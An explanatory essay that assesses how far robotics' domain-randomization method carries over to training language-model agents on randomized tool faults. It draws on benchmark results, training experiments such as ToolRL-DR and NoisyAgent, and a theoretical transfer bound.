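# Where the Domain Randomization Analogy Breaks Down for Language-Model Agents

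## What domain randomization is and what a tool fault is

Domain randomization is a method for training robots in simulation. Engineers build many simulators that differ at random in friction, weight, lighting or delay, and train a single controller to cope with all of them, rather than building one simulator that matches the real world as closely as possible. If the variation is wide enough, the real world should fall within it. In 2026 several research groups applied the method to language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling other software. Their training environments break or alter that software at random. How similar the two uses are depends on what roboticists vary and on what goes wrong with software.

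### Policies, simulators and the gap

A robot's controller is called a policy, a rule that maps what the robot has observed so far to its next action. The rule is often a neural network, and reinforcement learning is a common way to train it. The network tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to increase its total reward. This takes many attempts. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used about 100 million samples to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. A cluster of 100 processor cores simulated them in about eight hours. The real arm, running at 25 steps a second, would need about a month and a half of continuous motion to collect the same number, and much of that motion would be random movement near expensive hardware.

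So the policy practices in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the current state and the chosen action. Simulators are wrong in many small ways, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), gives a long list. For instance, most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, and few model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and weakens the motors. A policy can also learn to exploit the errors, scoring well through moves that no physical robot could make.

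The sim-to-real gap is the performance a policy loses when it moves from its training environment to the real one. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the score in simulation minus the score in reality on the same metric. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) instead compares the policy's real-world score with that of the best possible policy for the real world. A policy that scores equally badly in simulation and reality therefore has no gap under the survey's definition but a large one under Chen's. Aljalbout and colleagues also separate the loss of performance from the mismatch between simulator and world that causes it. They note that nobody can remove the mismatch entirely, but a policy that tolerates it will transfer anyway.

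### The recipe

Domain randomization aims at that tolerance. Engineers first build a simulator and calibrate it, which means measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulated one until the two move alike. Then they list the quantities they are unsure of and choose a range for each. At the start of every training episode (one attempt at the task) the program draws a new value for each quantity, and one policy trains across all the episodes. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that achieves

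$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\big[\,J(\pi,\mu)\,\big]$$

where μ is one complete set of simulator values, ρ is the distribution that supplies them, and J(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in the simulator with those values. The target is an average over simulators, so a policy can score well on it and still fail in a few of them.

The best-known early demonstration was in vision. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. The training images came from a crude renderer and did not look real. Every surface had a random texture (a flat color, a gradient or a checker pattern), the lights and camera position varied, and each scene held zero to ten distractor objects. On 480 photographs of a real table, the detector was still accurate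 to about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Tobin and colleagues hypothesized that, with enough variety in training, a network would treat the real world as one more variation. The detector learned from labeled images and takes no actions, so the result is about perception and does not show whether the method works for control.

Peng and colleagues applied domain randomization to robot control. They randomized 95 numbers in the puck simulator. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter of its default to four times that, the puck's friction from 0.1 to 5, and the table's height from 73 to 77 cm. Most values stayed fixed within an episode, while sensor noise and the delay between actions changed at every step. On the real arm, a simple network trained without randomization failed all 10 trials. With randomization, the same kind of network succeeded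 in 67% of 12 trials, and a network with a memory of earlier steps succeeded in 89% of 28. The trial counts are small, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference between no successes and 67%.

The ranges are hard to choose. According to *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023), a policy trained on narrow ranges may fail outside them, while one trained on very wide ranges becomes over-cautious and no longer performs well anywhere. *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) still lists trading accuracy for robustness among the method's drawbacks, along with the computing power it takes.

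In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) automated the choice of ranges while training a five-fingered robot hand to turn the cube's faces. Their algorithm, automatic domain randomization, starts each range at a single calibrated value. From time to time it sets one quantity to the edge of its current range, draws the others as usual and records how well the policy performs. If the average result is above an upper threshold, the edge moves outward by a fixed step; if it is below a lower threshold, the edge moves back in. The ranges therefore grow only as fast as the policy can handle them.

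Akkaya and colleagues ran ten trials per policy on the physical hand, using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. Their best policy completed half of a standard scramble in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. With cameras alone, the rates were 20% and zero. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 1.8 successful moves per trial, against 26.8 for the best policy, but the best policy had trained for months on far more computing power. The comparison is fairer on an easier task, turning a block to a requested orientation, because the two methods had equal training time. On the real hand, the automatic ranges gave 13.3 successes in a row and the manually chosen ranges gave 2.7.

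### Ignoring what varies, or adapting to it

Randomization can help a policy in two ways. If the varied quantity doesn't affect the right action, the policy learns to ignore it. A table's color carries no information about where the cone stands, so a detector trained on thousands of random colors does best by ignoring color. The right push does depend on friction, so a policy that ignores friction has to use a compromise push that is tolerable on most tables. A policy with memory can learn to adapt instead, by observing how far the puck slid the first time, inferring something about the surface and pushing differently the next time.

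The second route needs a policy that uses its history. Chen and colleagues prove guarantees for randomization under stated assumptions, and they treat memory as critical to those guarantees. The puck experiment also suggests that memory matters, with 89% for the policy with memory against 67% for the one without it.

Akkaya and colleagues looked for this adaptation directly in 10,000 simulated trials. The hand's first flip of the cube took roughly 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds each. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory in mid-trial, the next flip slowed down again. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then declined, but stayed above the level of an intact hand. They also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were near chance at the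 start of a trial and more than 80% correct later on. Predictions of the cube's mass were only 50 to 60% correct, perhaps because mass matters less for turning the faces.

This kind of adaptation requires the hidden quantities to stay fixed long enough for the policy to infer them. When Akkaya and colleagues resampled all the physics parameters mid-trial, the policy failed more often than when they erased its memory, presumably because it kept relying on what it had inferred about the old physics.

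### A short list, not a smooth one

Physics can change abruptly, as software does, so smoothness only partly distinguishes robots from software. A fingertip on an object sticks, slips or lets go, with abrupt changes between these states. Once one face of a Rubik's cube has turned past a certain angle, the faces perpendicular to it lock. The parameters being randomized can also be discrete. Tobin's textures come in three types and the distractor objects in whole numbers, and Tiboni and colleagues note that their method could draw from a discrete set of object shapes.

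The robotics experiments all randomize a short list of quantities that someone fixed in advance. Peng's 95 numbers are of a few kinds: masses, damping, friction, table height, motor gains, delay and noise. Automatic domain randomization changes the ranges on such a list but adds no entries. No list contains everything that happens to a real robot, but an unlisted event sometimes affects the robot by changing a listed quantity. For example, Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, which the simulation had never included, and the policy succeeded 91% of the time. The packet mostly reduced the puck's friction, which was on the list.

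### Doubts from inside robotics

Some roboticists doubt that domain randomization deserves its reputation. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot, Laikago, to walk in simulation without randomizing its physics, and the policies worked on the real machine. The trotting policy could carry about 9 kg of extra load in simulation and 10 kg on the real robot. When the policy had no estimate of the body's velocity among its inputs, the robot fell over sideways, even with randomization. Stiffer motor settings also made the transfer fail, with or without randomization. The paper concludes that the method is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings.

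Adding randomization to a design that already worked also reduced the trotting policy's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second. Randomizing delay did help, however. Policies trained without varied delays failed beyond 17 milliseconds, while one trained on delays of up to 20 milliseconds coped with 32. They advise finding out which quantities matter and randomizing only those.

In the puck experiment, real-world success fell from 89% to 29% when Peng and colleagues stopped varying the delay between actions. It fell to 25% without sensor noise, but only to 64% with the arm's masses fixed. Like Xie and colleagues, they found that some quantities matter far more than others and that delay is one of the important ones. The two groups differ on friction. Peng's puck policy needed friction to be varied, while Xie and colleagues had not found it to be a significant problem for a walking robot.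 The right quantities to vary depend on the task and the machine, so choosing them takes some knowledge of both.

### An agent's loop, and how its tools fail

A language-model agent also has a policy, in the same sense. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with imperfect inputs and tools, spells out the correspondence. The model starts with a user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it accepts. A tool is a piece of software such as a database, a web service or a command shell. The model's action is a structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result, also as text, to what the model has already read. The model then either makes another call or gives a final answer. It cannot observe the code behind each tool or the state of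 the servers that run it, much as the robot arm cannot observe friction.

A tool fault is any departure of a tool's behavior from what its description promises. Take an agent that handles orders for a shop:

| Fault | What the agent reads | Kind | If the agent repeats the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | "Tool execution timed out" | loud | it usually works |
| Rate limit | Error 429, too many requests | loud | it works after a wait |
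| Renamed parameter | "Parameter client_id no longer valid" | loud | it fails until the agent changes the call |
| Stale value | Yesterday's stock count, in the usual format | silent | the same count, until the stored copy refreshes |
| Partial list | 50 of a customer's 212 orders, with no mention of the rest | silent | the same 50 orders |

A loud fault comes with an explicit error, while a silent fault returns well-formed output that is wrong, out of date or incomplete, with no sign of the problem in the text. An agent can notice a silent fault only by comparing the output with something else it knows, for example by checking an order total against the list of items.

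The last column shows whether a fault is transient or persistent. A transient fault disappears when the agent repeats the call, sometimes after a pause, and a persistent fault does not. Loud and silent faults can each be either kind. For example, a renamed parameter is loud and persistent, while a stock count that is out of date for a second because one copy of a database lags behind another is silent and transient.

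The boundaries depend partly on how engineers set up the surrounding software. Zhou and colleagues cite a reported problem in LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, whose default settings put no limit on how long a request may take, so a slow tool can hang the agent indefinitely. The timeout becomes a loud fault only once someone sets a limit. Until then, the agent receives no output from the tool.

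The benchmark contains six runtime faults: a timeout, a rate limit, a refused login, a server error, garbled output and an invalid parameter. In each test, the software intercepts the agent's first call and returns an error message instead of the result. An agent that then retries with the correct tool gets full credit. The agent therefore sees an error in every test, rather than a stale value or a partial list. All six faults are also transient in the benchmark, although in a live service an invalid parameter would keep failing until the agent changed its call.

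## The case for randomizing tool faults as roboticists randomize physics

Developers usually train and test agents on clearly worded requests and tools that always work. Real users make typing errors and real services time out, so agents perform worse once people start using them, much as robots do when they leave the simulator. Some researchers conclude that these are the same problem. If so, roboticists' remedies, including domain randomization, should work for agents too.

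### The sim-to-real gap in four parts

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, make this argument most directly. A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that developers adapt to many tasks. In their view, researchers who treat the unreliability of agents as a new phenomenon are "reinventing the wheel". They propose to describe it with the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward. Training takes place in a simulated process and deployment in a real one. Liu and colleagues define the gap as Da and colleagues do, and they trace it to differences in four places. For each place they match a cause in robotics with one for agents:

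| Part | Cause in robotics | Counterpart for an agent | Remedies from robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy, partial or delayed sensor readings | Typing errors, irrelevant text, requests in other languages, faulty speech transcripts | Randomize images and sensing; align simulated data with real data; combine several sensors |
| Action | Simplified controls, imperfect motors, delay | Tools that overlap in function or share a name | Block unsafe actions; train with delays and disturbed actions |
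| Transition | Wrong masses, friction or other dynamics | Timeouts, partial failures, truncated output | Randomize the dynamics; learn a correction from simulated to real outcomes; train for the worst case within set bounds |
| Reward | A training reward that omits part of the real goal | A reward for correct answers that ignores price and waiting time | Add intermediate rewards; adjust rewards with data from the real environment |

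Liu and colleagues then sketch how the remedies would carry over to agents. For the observation part, trainers would add typing errors and paraphrases to requests while keeping the correct action the same. An agent can learn to ignore such changes, as Tobin's detector learned to ignore the color of a table. An agent can't ignore a failed call, so for the transition part they suggest making a first call return an error and checking whether the agent recovers. They would also raise the rate of timeouts as training proceeds, much as automatic domain randomization widens its ranges, and explicitly reward finishing a task after a tool has failed.

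The comparison has mathematical support, because neither a robot nor an agent can observe everything that affects the outcome of its actions. For an agent, the hidden part includes what the user wants, as Zhou and colleagues point out. A memory of earlier steps helped the puck-pushing arm, and a language-model agent has such a memory from the start, because it rereads the conversation and tool results before each decision.

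Simulating faults also has a practical benefit, because a good service may fail so rarely that an agent in training almost never sees an error. A simulated service can fail as often as the trainer likes without harming customers.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the observation part with results from a study of multilingual tool use. Users write in many languages, but a tool usually expects its parameters in one fixed form, often English. When the requests changed from English to Chinese, the error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in a parameter in Chinese that the tool could not accept. These results show a gap for some agents, but Liu and colleagues' paper is a research agenda and reports no training experiments, so it remains unclear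 whether randomization would close the gap.

### How much accuracy agents lose

AgentRobustBench attempts to measure the gap in each of the four parts. The same study appeared in May 2026 under the title *When Simulation Lies*, with the benchmark named RobustBench-TC. Two of its authors, Xiyang Hu and Hua Wei, also co-wrote the argument by Liu and colleagues, so the two papers don't provide independent support for each other.

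The benchmark starts from 199 tasks that Zhou and colleagues selected from five existing tests of tool use. Each is a single-turn task, in which the agent receives one prompt and the benchmark scores the call it makes in reply. One prompt is "What is the capital of Brazil?", and the agent can choose among tools for a country's largest city, its capital and its population. The correct answer is a call to the capital tool with Brazil as the country.

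The researchers then change the tasks in 22 ways, which they call perturbations:

- Four concern observation. They add typing errors to the request, or paraphrase the request, the description of a tool or the description of a parameter.
- Six concern the available actions. Five add a second tool with the same name as the right one but with a missing or wrong description or set of parameters. The other adds tools that look similar and do something else.
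- Six concern what the benchmark calls reward. They add a near-copy of a tool and details of price or speed. In one type, a tool's name ends in "Budget" although its description gives a higher price, and the user has asked for a cheap option.
- Six are the runtime errors described earlier, such as timeouts and rate limits.

Zhou and colleagues classify these perturbations under "reward" because price and speed affect which tool is the better choice. The training reward stays the same, though, and the perturbations could equally count as changes to what the agent observes, because they alter names and descriptions that it reads.

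Applying every perturbation to every task that allows it gives 3,522 altered cases. Fifty-one of the original tasks come from a source without a suitable single correct tool, so the action and reward perturbations don't apply to them. Language models wrote the paraphrases, and another model checked a sample of 196 altered texts for changes of meaning. It rated every type above 4.7 out of 5 on average and found no shift in the user's intent.

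Zhou and colleagues based each type of perturbation on a GitHub bug report or a published study. In one report, a user's misspelling led an agent to call a tool that didn't exist, and the program crashed. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name and the software hung. The team reopened every report to check that it matched, and replaced two that didn't. They acknowledge that four of the 22 types lack an exactly matching report, so for those they rely on related problems and on research into how the wording of a description affects an agent's choice. This is a better basis than guesswork, but a bug report shows only that a problem happened at least once, not how often it happens.

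They tested 21 models. All but one were open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the exception was OpenAI's o4-mini. Simple fixed rules scored the answers. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original tasks and the number of percentage points it lost, on average, in each part:

| Model | Original tasks | Observation | Action | Reward | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
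| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 1.9 | 17.1 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4% | 4.9 | 17.3 | 42.9 | 29.6 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9% | 3.4 | 12.0 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| o4-mini | 70.9% | 4.9 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 27.6 |

The observation perturbations lowered the score of each of the 21 models by less than 5 points, while the reward perturbations lowered scores by about 40 points on average and the runtime errors by about 30. The most useful result for those who favor randomization is that the 32-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 both succeed about 38% of the time after a runtime error, although the larger one is better on the original tasks. In the LoopTool family, larger models did worse than smaller ones after errors. If size alone doesn't help, developers have a reason to change the training. The largest models tested have 32 billion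 parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, so the result may not hold for those.

The averages also depend on which perturbations the researchers chose. Paraphrases did almost no harm, while typing errors alone lowered scores by 3 to 13 points, so the observation average is small partly because three of its four changes are mild. The reward average is large partly because of two of its six perturbation types, in which the correct tool has a shortened name. In a published example, the request is still about the capital of Brazil and doesn't mention price or speed, and the agent calls `country_info.capital` as before. It scores zero because the benchmark now accepts only the newly added `cou_info.cap`, which the agent could recognize only from its description. Many users would be content with the agent's choice. Without these two types, o4-mini's average loss in the reward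 part would be about 13 points instead of 33.

Success also varies with the type of runtime error. After a timeout, o4-mini succeeded 62% of the time, but after a rate limit it succeeded only 7% of the time. The benchmark gives credit for an immediate retry even after a refused login, when retrying with the same password would normally fail.

### Training on altered examples

Zhou and colleagues next tried the remedy. Their method, ToolRL-DR, takes an existing way of training tool use and changes only the data:

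1. The starting point is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, and a public training program called ToolRL.
2. ToolRL shows the model a request and a list of tools, and the model writes four different answers. The program gives each up to 4 points, 1 for the correct format and 3 for the right tool and parameters. It then adjusts the model toward the answers that scored above the group's average. This is a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization.
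3. The original program uses 4,000 unaltered examples. ToolRL-DR replaces them with altered ones, drawn in equal shares from the 16 observation, action and reward types. A second version keeps about half the original examples.
4. The six runtime errors stay out of training altogether. Everything else, including the code, the starting model and the settings, stays the same.

The researchers left out runtime errors partly by necessity, since each training example is a fixed text with a known correct call, and a timeout occurs only when software runs. The omission also let them test transfer. They expected the model to improve on the kinds of change it had practiced but not on runtime errors.

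This setup is closer to Tobin's detector than to Peng's robot arm. The model sees varied inputs and learns to give the right answer to each, but no tool runs during training, so its answers have no consequences.

All three models in the comparison come from the same 3-billion-parameter starting point. The columns on the right give the gap in accuracy between original and altered tasks:

| Training examples | Original tasks | Observation | Action | Reward | Runtime errors |
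|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaltered | 0.638 | 0.020 | 0.143 | 0.450 | 0.315 |
| About half altered | 0.658 | 0.049 | 0.152 | 0.364 | 0.232 |
| All altered | 0.643 | 0.009 | 0.147 | 0.331 | 0.231 |

The reward gap shrank by about a quarter, from 0.450 to 0.331. Accuracy on reward perturbations rose from 27% to 44% when the two types with shortened names were left out, so the improvement doesn't depend on those doubtful cases. Accuracy on the original tasks stayed the same within the margin of error, which matters because making robots more robust often lowers their performance under normal conditions. Performance on the action perturbations didn't change, even though the model was trained on them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a model of this size can't tell the duplicate tools apart.

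Surprisingly, the gap for runtime errors fell by about 27%, from 0.315 to 0.231, although training included no such errors. (The starting model, before any training with ToolRL, already had a gap of only 0.237.) Accuracy rose from 34% to 47% after a server error and from 7% to 19% after a rate limit, but by only about 2 points after garbled output.

To explain the transfer, Zhou and colleagues examined the failures. The model trained on unaltered examples failed 808 of 1,194 tests, which covered six runtime errors on each of 199 tasks. In 47.0% of these failures, it made no second call and told the user, for example, that the tool seemed to have failed and that they should try again later. In one case, a user had supplied an account token and asked for a bank balance. The call timed out, and the model asked for the token again, although it was still in the conversation. In the remaining 53.0%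 of the failures, the model made another call but chose the wrong tool or parameters.

The model trained on altered examples failed 702 tests, and the share of failures without a second call fell to 34.2%. Omitted calls dropped from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, so the model gave up less often and most of its additional attempts succeeded. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a more persistent retry policy, which the model learned from practice with difficult inputs and then applied to errors it had never seen.

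Supporters of the analogy can point to Peng's arm, which coped with the packet of chips because it had practiced with many values of friction. Persistence might play a similar role for an agent, as a general ability that many kinds of practice improve. The comparison is loose, however, because roboticists can measure how a packet changes friction, but nobody has identified a quantity that a misleading tool name and a timeout share. The failure counts are consistent with the persistence explanation but don't distinguish it from other explanations.

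The size of the effect is also uncertain, because each version of the data had a single training run and the reported margins of error cover only the choice of test tasks. Another run might give a somewhat different result. The second version offers some reassurance, since it was a separate run and reached nearly the same runtime-error gap. But it also complicates the paper's claim that more altered data gives smaller losses. That pattern appears for the reward perturbations, but for runtime errors, half the altered data worked as well as all of it.

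More persistence helps only if the next call works. When the same timeout could recur up to three times instead of once, the accuracy of the model trained on unaltered examples fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. Zhou and colleagues did not report this test for ToolRL-DR.

They acknowledge other limits. All the tasks are single-turn, whereas an agent in a longer conversation can ask for clarification but also build up mistakes. They trained only one small model on about 4,000 examples, so nobody knows whether the method works at 14 or 32 billion parameters. About 0.23 of the runtime-error gap remains, and they expect closing it to require training with real error responses and a reward for recovering from them.

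### Faults in the middle of a conversation

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyAgent, a method that trains an agent with error responses on tasks that take many steps. The agent handles customer requests in a simulated business, using simulated tools that give access to orders, bookings and accounts. During training, another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, plays the customer.

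The model that plays the customer also disturbs these conversations. It makes the customer's request vague, contradictory or full of irrelevant detail, while keeping the underlying task the same and solvable. It also alters some of the tool results that the agent receives, so a call may return an error, a lot of unnecessary information, or an answer that is incomplete, wrong or inconsistent. Some of these changes are silent faults, which makes the training broader than AgentRobustBench's six error messages.

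Too much disturbance can prevent an agent from learning anything, so the method limits it. The agent attempts each task many times in parallel, and at most half of the attempts contain disturbances. The learning algorithm then compares each attempt only with others of its own kind. If attempt *i* earned reward r_i, the algorithm computes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards among the undisturbed attempts if *i* is one of them, or among the disturbed attempts otherwise. A good attempt under difficult conditions therefore counts as good, even if its reward is below that of most easy attempts.

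NoisyAgent starts training without disturbances and raises the difficulty as the agent progresses. It regularly compares success rates on the same tasks with and without disturbances. When the difference falls below 0.05, it disturbs a larger share of attempts and makes the disturbances more frequent and severe. This schedule resembles Akkaya's automatic ranges, but those could also narrow when performance dropped. The description of NoisyAgent includes no such step.

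Chen, Cai and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and compared NoisyAgent with three methods that train without disturbances. The fairest comparison is with GSPO, because NoisyAgent is GSPO with the disturbances added. The table gives the average percentage of tasks that the agent completed over four runs, first for GSPO and then for NoisyAgent:

| Type of business | 8B, disturbed tests | 8B, clean tests | 32B, disturbed tests | 32B, clean tests |
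|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 31.8 → 36.4 | 46.5 → 47.6 | 37.7 → 43.2 | 58.6 → 60.3 |
| Airline | 32.5 → 38.0 | 37.5 → 40.0 | 39.0 → 46.0 | 46.5 → 49.5 |
| Telecom | 34.4 → 38.4 | 39.0 → 40.8 | 39.3 → 43.4 | 43.9 → 45.4 |
| Food delivery | 16.0 → 21.5 | 21.3 → 22.3 | 23.8 → 28.8 | 27.3 → 29.0 |
| In-store services | 15.0 → 16.3 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 17.5 → 22.0 | 30.5 → 32.3 |
| Travel booking | 2.8 → 4.8 | 4.5 → 5.0 | 7.5 → 9.5 | 9.0 → 9.8 |

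NoisyAgent did better in all 24 comparisons, by about 1 to 7 points on the disturbed tests and 0.5 to 3 points on the clean tests. For the smaller model in retail, the difference between clean and disturbed tests shrank only from 14.7 points to 11.2.

The improvement on clean tests would be the more remarkable finding, because Xie's walking robot lost speed when it trained with randomized physics. Chen, Cai and colleagues suggest that the disturbances make the tasks harder in a useful way and teach the agent to recover from mistakes in general. Each improvement is small, and the paper gives no margins of error. Their consistent direction makes pure luck less likely, but the comparisons aren't independent because they use the same tasks and two models from one family.

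A separate experiment with the smaller model, on food delivery, indicates which parts of the method matter:

| Version | Disturbed tests | Clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No disturbances | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Disturbances in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| No training | 11.75 | 13.75 |

An agent trained with disturbances in every attempt did worse than one trained without any, even on the disturbed tests. Roboticists see the same pattern when they randomize physics over too wide a range. Gradually increasing the difficulty added only 1.5 points, so the method seems to work because it mixes clean and disturbed attempts.

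ToolRL-DR had no such trouble, although one version used only altered examples. The tasks may explain the difference. An altered single-turn example still has one correct call that the model can find in four tries. In a long conversation with many disturbances, every attempt may fail, and then the algorithm has no better attempt to learn from. NoisyAgent's training program discards any group of attempts that all earn the same reward.

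ToolRL-DR made a model retry more often, while NoisyAgent's smaller model made fewer tool calls. On the disturbed retail tests, it made 11.4 calls per conversation, compared with 13.9 for the same model without training, and wrote about twice as much text to the customer. But both agents got better at making the call that the task depended on. In one retail case, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained model verified the customer's identity, found both orders, received confirmation and then began to recommend desk lamps. The trained model returned the two items. Under disturbance, NoisyAgent completed 23 retail tasks that the untrained model didn't. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered all the information but never taken the final step.

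It is unclear how far these results extend beyond the test conditions. Several of the same researchers built AgentNoiseBench, the source of the disturbed tests, and it also divides disturbances into those from users and those from tools. The test faults are therefore much like those in training. The main text also says that the training tasks were artificially generated, while the appendix lists tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, which also supply the clean tests. The methods that trained without disturbances seem to have used the same tasks, so the comparison with them is still fair. But the agents may have been familiar with the kinds of task in the tests, and the improvement could be smaller in an unfamiliar business with its own tools.

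## The case that software faults break the conditions randomization relies on

ToolRL-DR and NoisyAgent made agents somewhat more reliable in tests with simulated faults. Anyone who uses such training hopes the improvement will carry over to real software, whose faults nobody can list in full. Roboticists have the same hope about friction and delay, and Chen and colleagues proved it is justified under certain conditions. A skeptic can check whether software meets those conditions.

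That check is an inference, because Chen and colleagues write about robots, and their examples of hidden quantities are friction and wind. No published paper seems to apply their theorems to software tools, and Liu and colleagues, who recommend randomization for agents, don't cite Chen and colleagues. There is little other theory to use. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on learning when an environment's dynamics change, lists two further results, one on how efficiently domain randomization uses data in linear systems and one on fitting the randomization to records of the real system.

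### One environment per episode

Chen and colleagues treat the simulator as a set U of environments that have the same states, actions and rewards and differ only in the transition rule. For a robot, the members of U could be tables with different friction. For an agent that handles a shop's orders, they could be versions of the shop's software: one that works correctly, one with the `client_id` parameter renamed, and one whose order search returns only the first 50 results.

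Each training episode samples an environment m from ν, the uniform distribution over U. The policy does not receive m as input. It acts for H steps, receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and can base its actions on everything it has observed so far in the episode. As in ordinary domain randomization, training seeks the policy with the highest average reward over U, π_DR. The theory applies to the case where training finds π_DR exactly, so any loss from imperfect training is additional.

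The real environment, m⋆, is an unknown member of U. In symbols, the gap as Chen defines it is

$$\mathrm{Gap} = V^{\star}(m^{\star}) - V(\pi_{DR},m^{\star})$$

Here V(π, m) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment m, and V⋆(m) is the highest expected total reward any policy can achieve there. The best policy for m⋆ is chosen with m⋆ already known. The gap can't exceed H, because every policy's total reward is between zero and H.

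### The bound and where it comes from

For an infinite set of environments, such as all tables with a friction between 0.1 and 5, the main theorem is

$$\mathrm{Gap} = O\!\left(\frac{D\,\sqrt{d_e\,H\,\log(H\cdot N)}}{\nu(C_\varepsilon)} + L\,\varepsilon\right)$$

The notation O(…) means that the gap is at most some constant times the expression in brackets. The paper doesn't give the constant. The other symbols are:

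| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | The average number of steps that the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the two states that are furthest apart in any member of U |
| H | The number of steps in the task |
| d_e | Roughly, how many observations can each still surprise a policy that remembers all the earlier ones |
| N | Roughly, how many sample environments it takes to have a close match for every member of U |
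| C_ε | The members of U within a small distance ε of m⋆ |
| ν(C_ε) | The chance that a training episode takes place in one of those members |
| L | How sharply the trained policy's reward changes with distance between environments near m⋆ |

If only H changes, the first term grows roughly with the square root of H. A policy loses about ten times as much reward on a task 100 times as long, so its loss per step falls. It has time to identify its environment and use that knowledge for the rest of the task. But for some sets of M environments, every policy loses at least a constant times √(D·M·H), no matter how developers train it.

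The proof compares the trained policy with one that Chen and colleagues construct by hand. The constructed policy starts with every environment in U as a candidate and acts as if it were in the one with the highest achievable reward. When its observations differ too much from what that candidate would produce, it discards the candidate and moves on to the one with the next highest achievable reward. It wastes some steps on wrong candidates, but its loss stays below some amount C in every environment in U.

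The trained policy has the highest average reward of any policy, so its average loss can't exceed C either. But its loss in a single environment can be much larger than the average. With ten equally likely environments and an average loss of 5, the policy might lose 50 in m⋆ and nothing in the other nine. In an infinite set, the group of environments near m⋆ replaces the single environment. The smaller that group's share of the training episodes, the more the policy can lose there, which is why the bound divides by ν(C_ε). The term L·ε accounts for the difference between m⋆ and its neighbors.

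### The real environment must be in the set

The first condition is that U contains m⋆. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) makes the same assumption to keep the problem tractable. Zhou and colleagues hope only that broad randomization makes deployment less likely to fall outside the training conditions.

The assumption that m⋆ is in U is hard to defend for software. A provider can release a new version of a tool after training ends, and that version may malfunction in a way nobody listed. If m⋆ isn't in U, the theorem doesn't apply.

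*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) studies a variant in which engineers fit ν to records of the real system. If the real system isn't in the set U, the fitted distribution settles on the mixture of members that best fits the records. Suppose a price tool starts to return euros instead of dollars, in the same format and without an error. If U contains only timeouts, rate limits and a working tool, the working tool probably fits the records best. Training on the fitted distribution would then not prepare the agent for any fault.

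Strictly, robots fail this condition too, because no simulator matches the real robot exactly. Randomization still works for them because the real robot usually behaves much like some member of U, as Peng's puck did with the packet of chips underneath. A near match is enough for robots only because small differences between environments have small effects, which is the smoothness condition discussed below.

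### Actions that nobody can undo

The second condition is that D is finite, meaning that the policy can get from any state to any other within D steps on average. Chen and colleagues regard this as natural for many robots, since an arm can return to an earlier position in a fixed amount of time. But an agent can't restore a record it deleted without a backup, or unsend an email. One such action in one member of U makes D infinite, and the bound no longer limits the gap.

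The policy constructed in the proof identifies its environment by experiment, so it needs to be able to return to the same state. In one version, it picks two candidate environments, finds the state and action for which they differ most, and returns to that state repeatedly until it has enough samples to rule one out. An agent can run a search 20 times to see whether the results are stable, but it can't send a confidential contract to each of a customer's addresses to find out which one is current.

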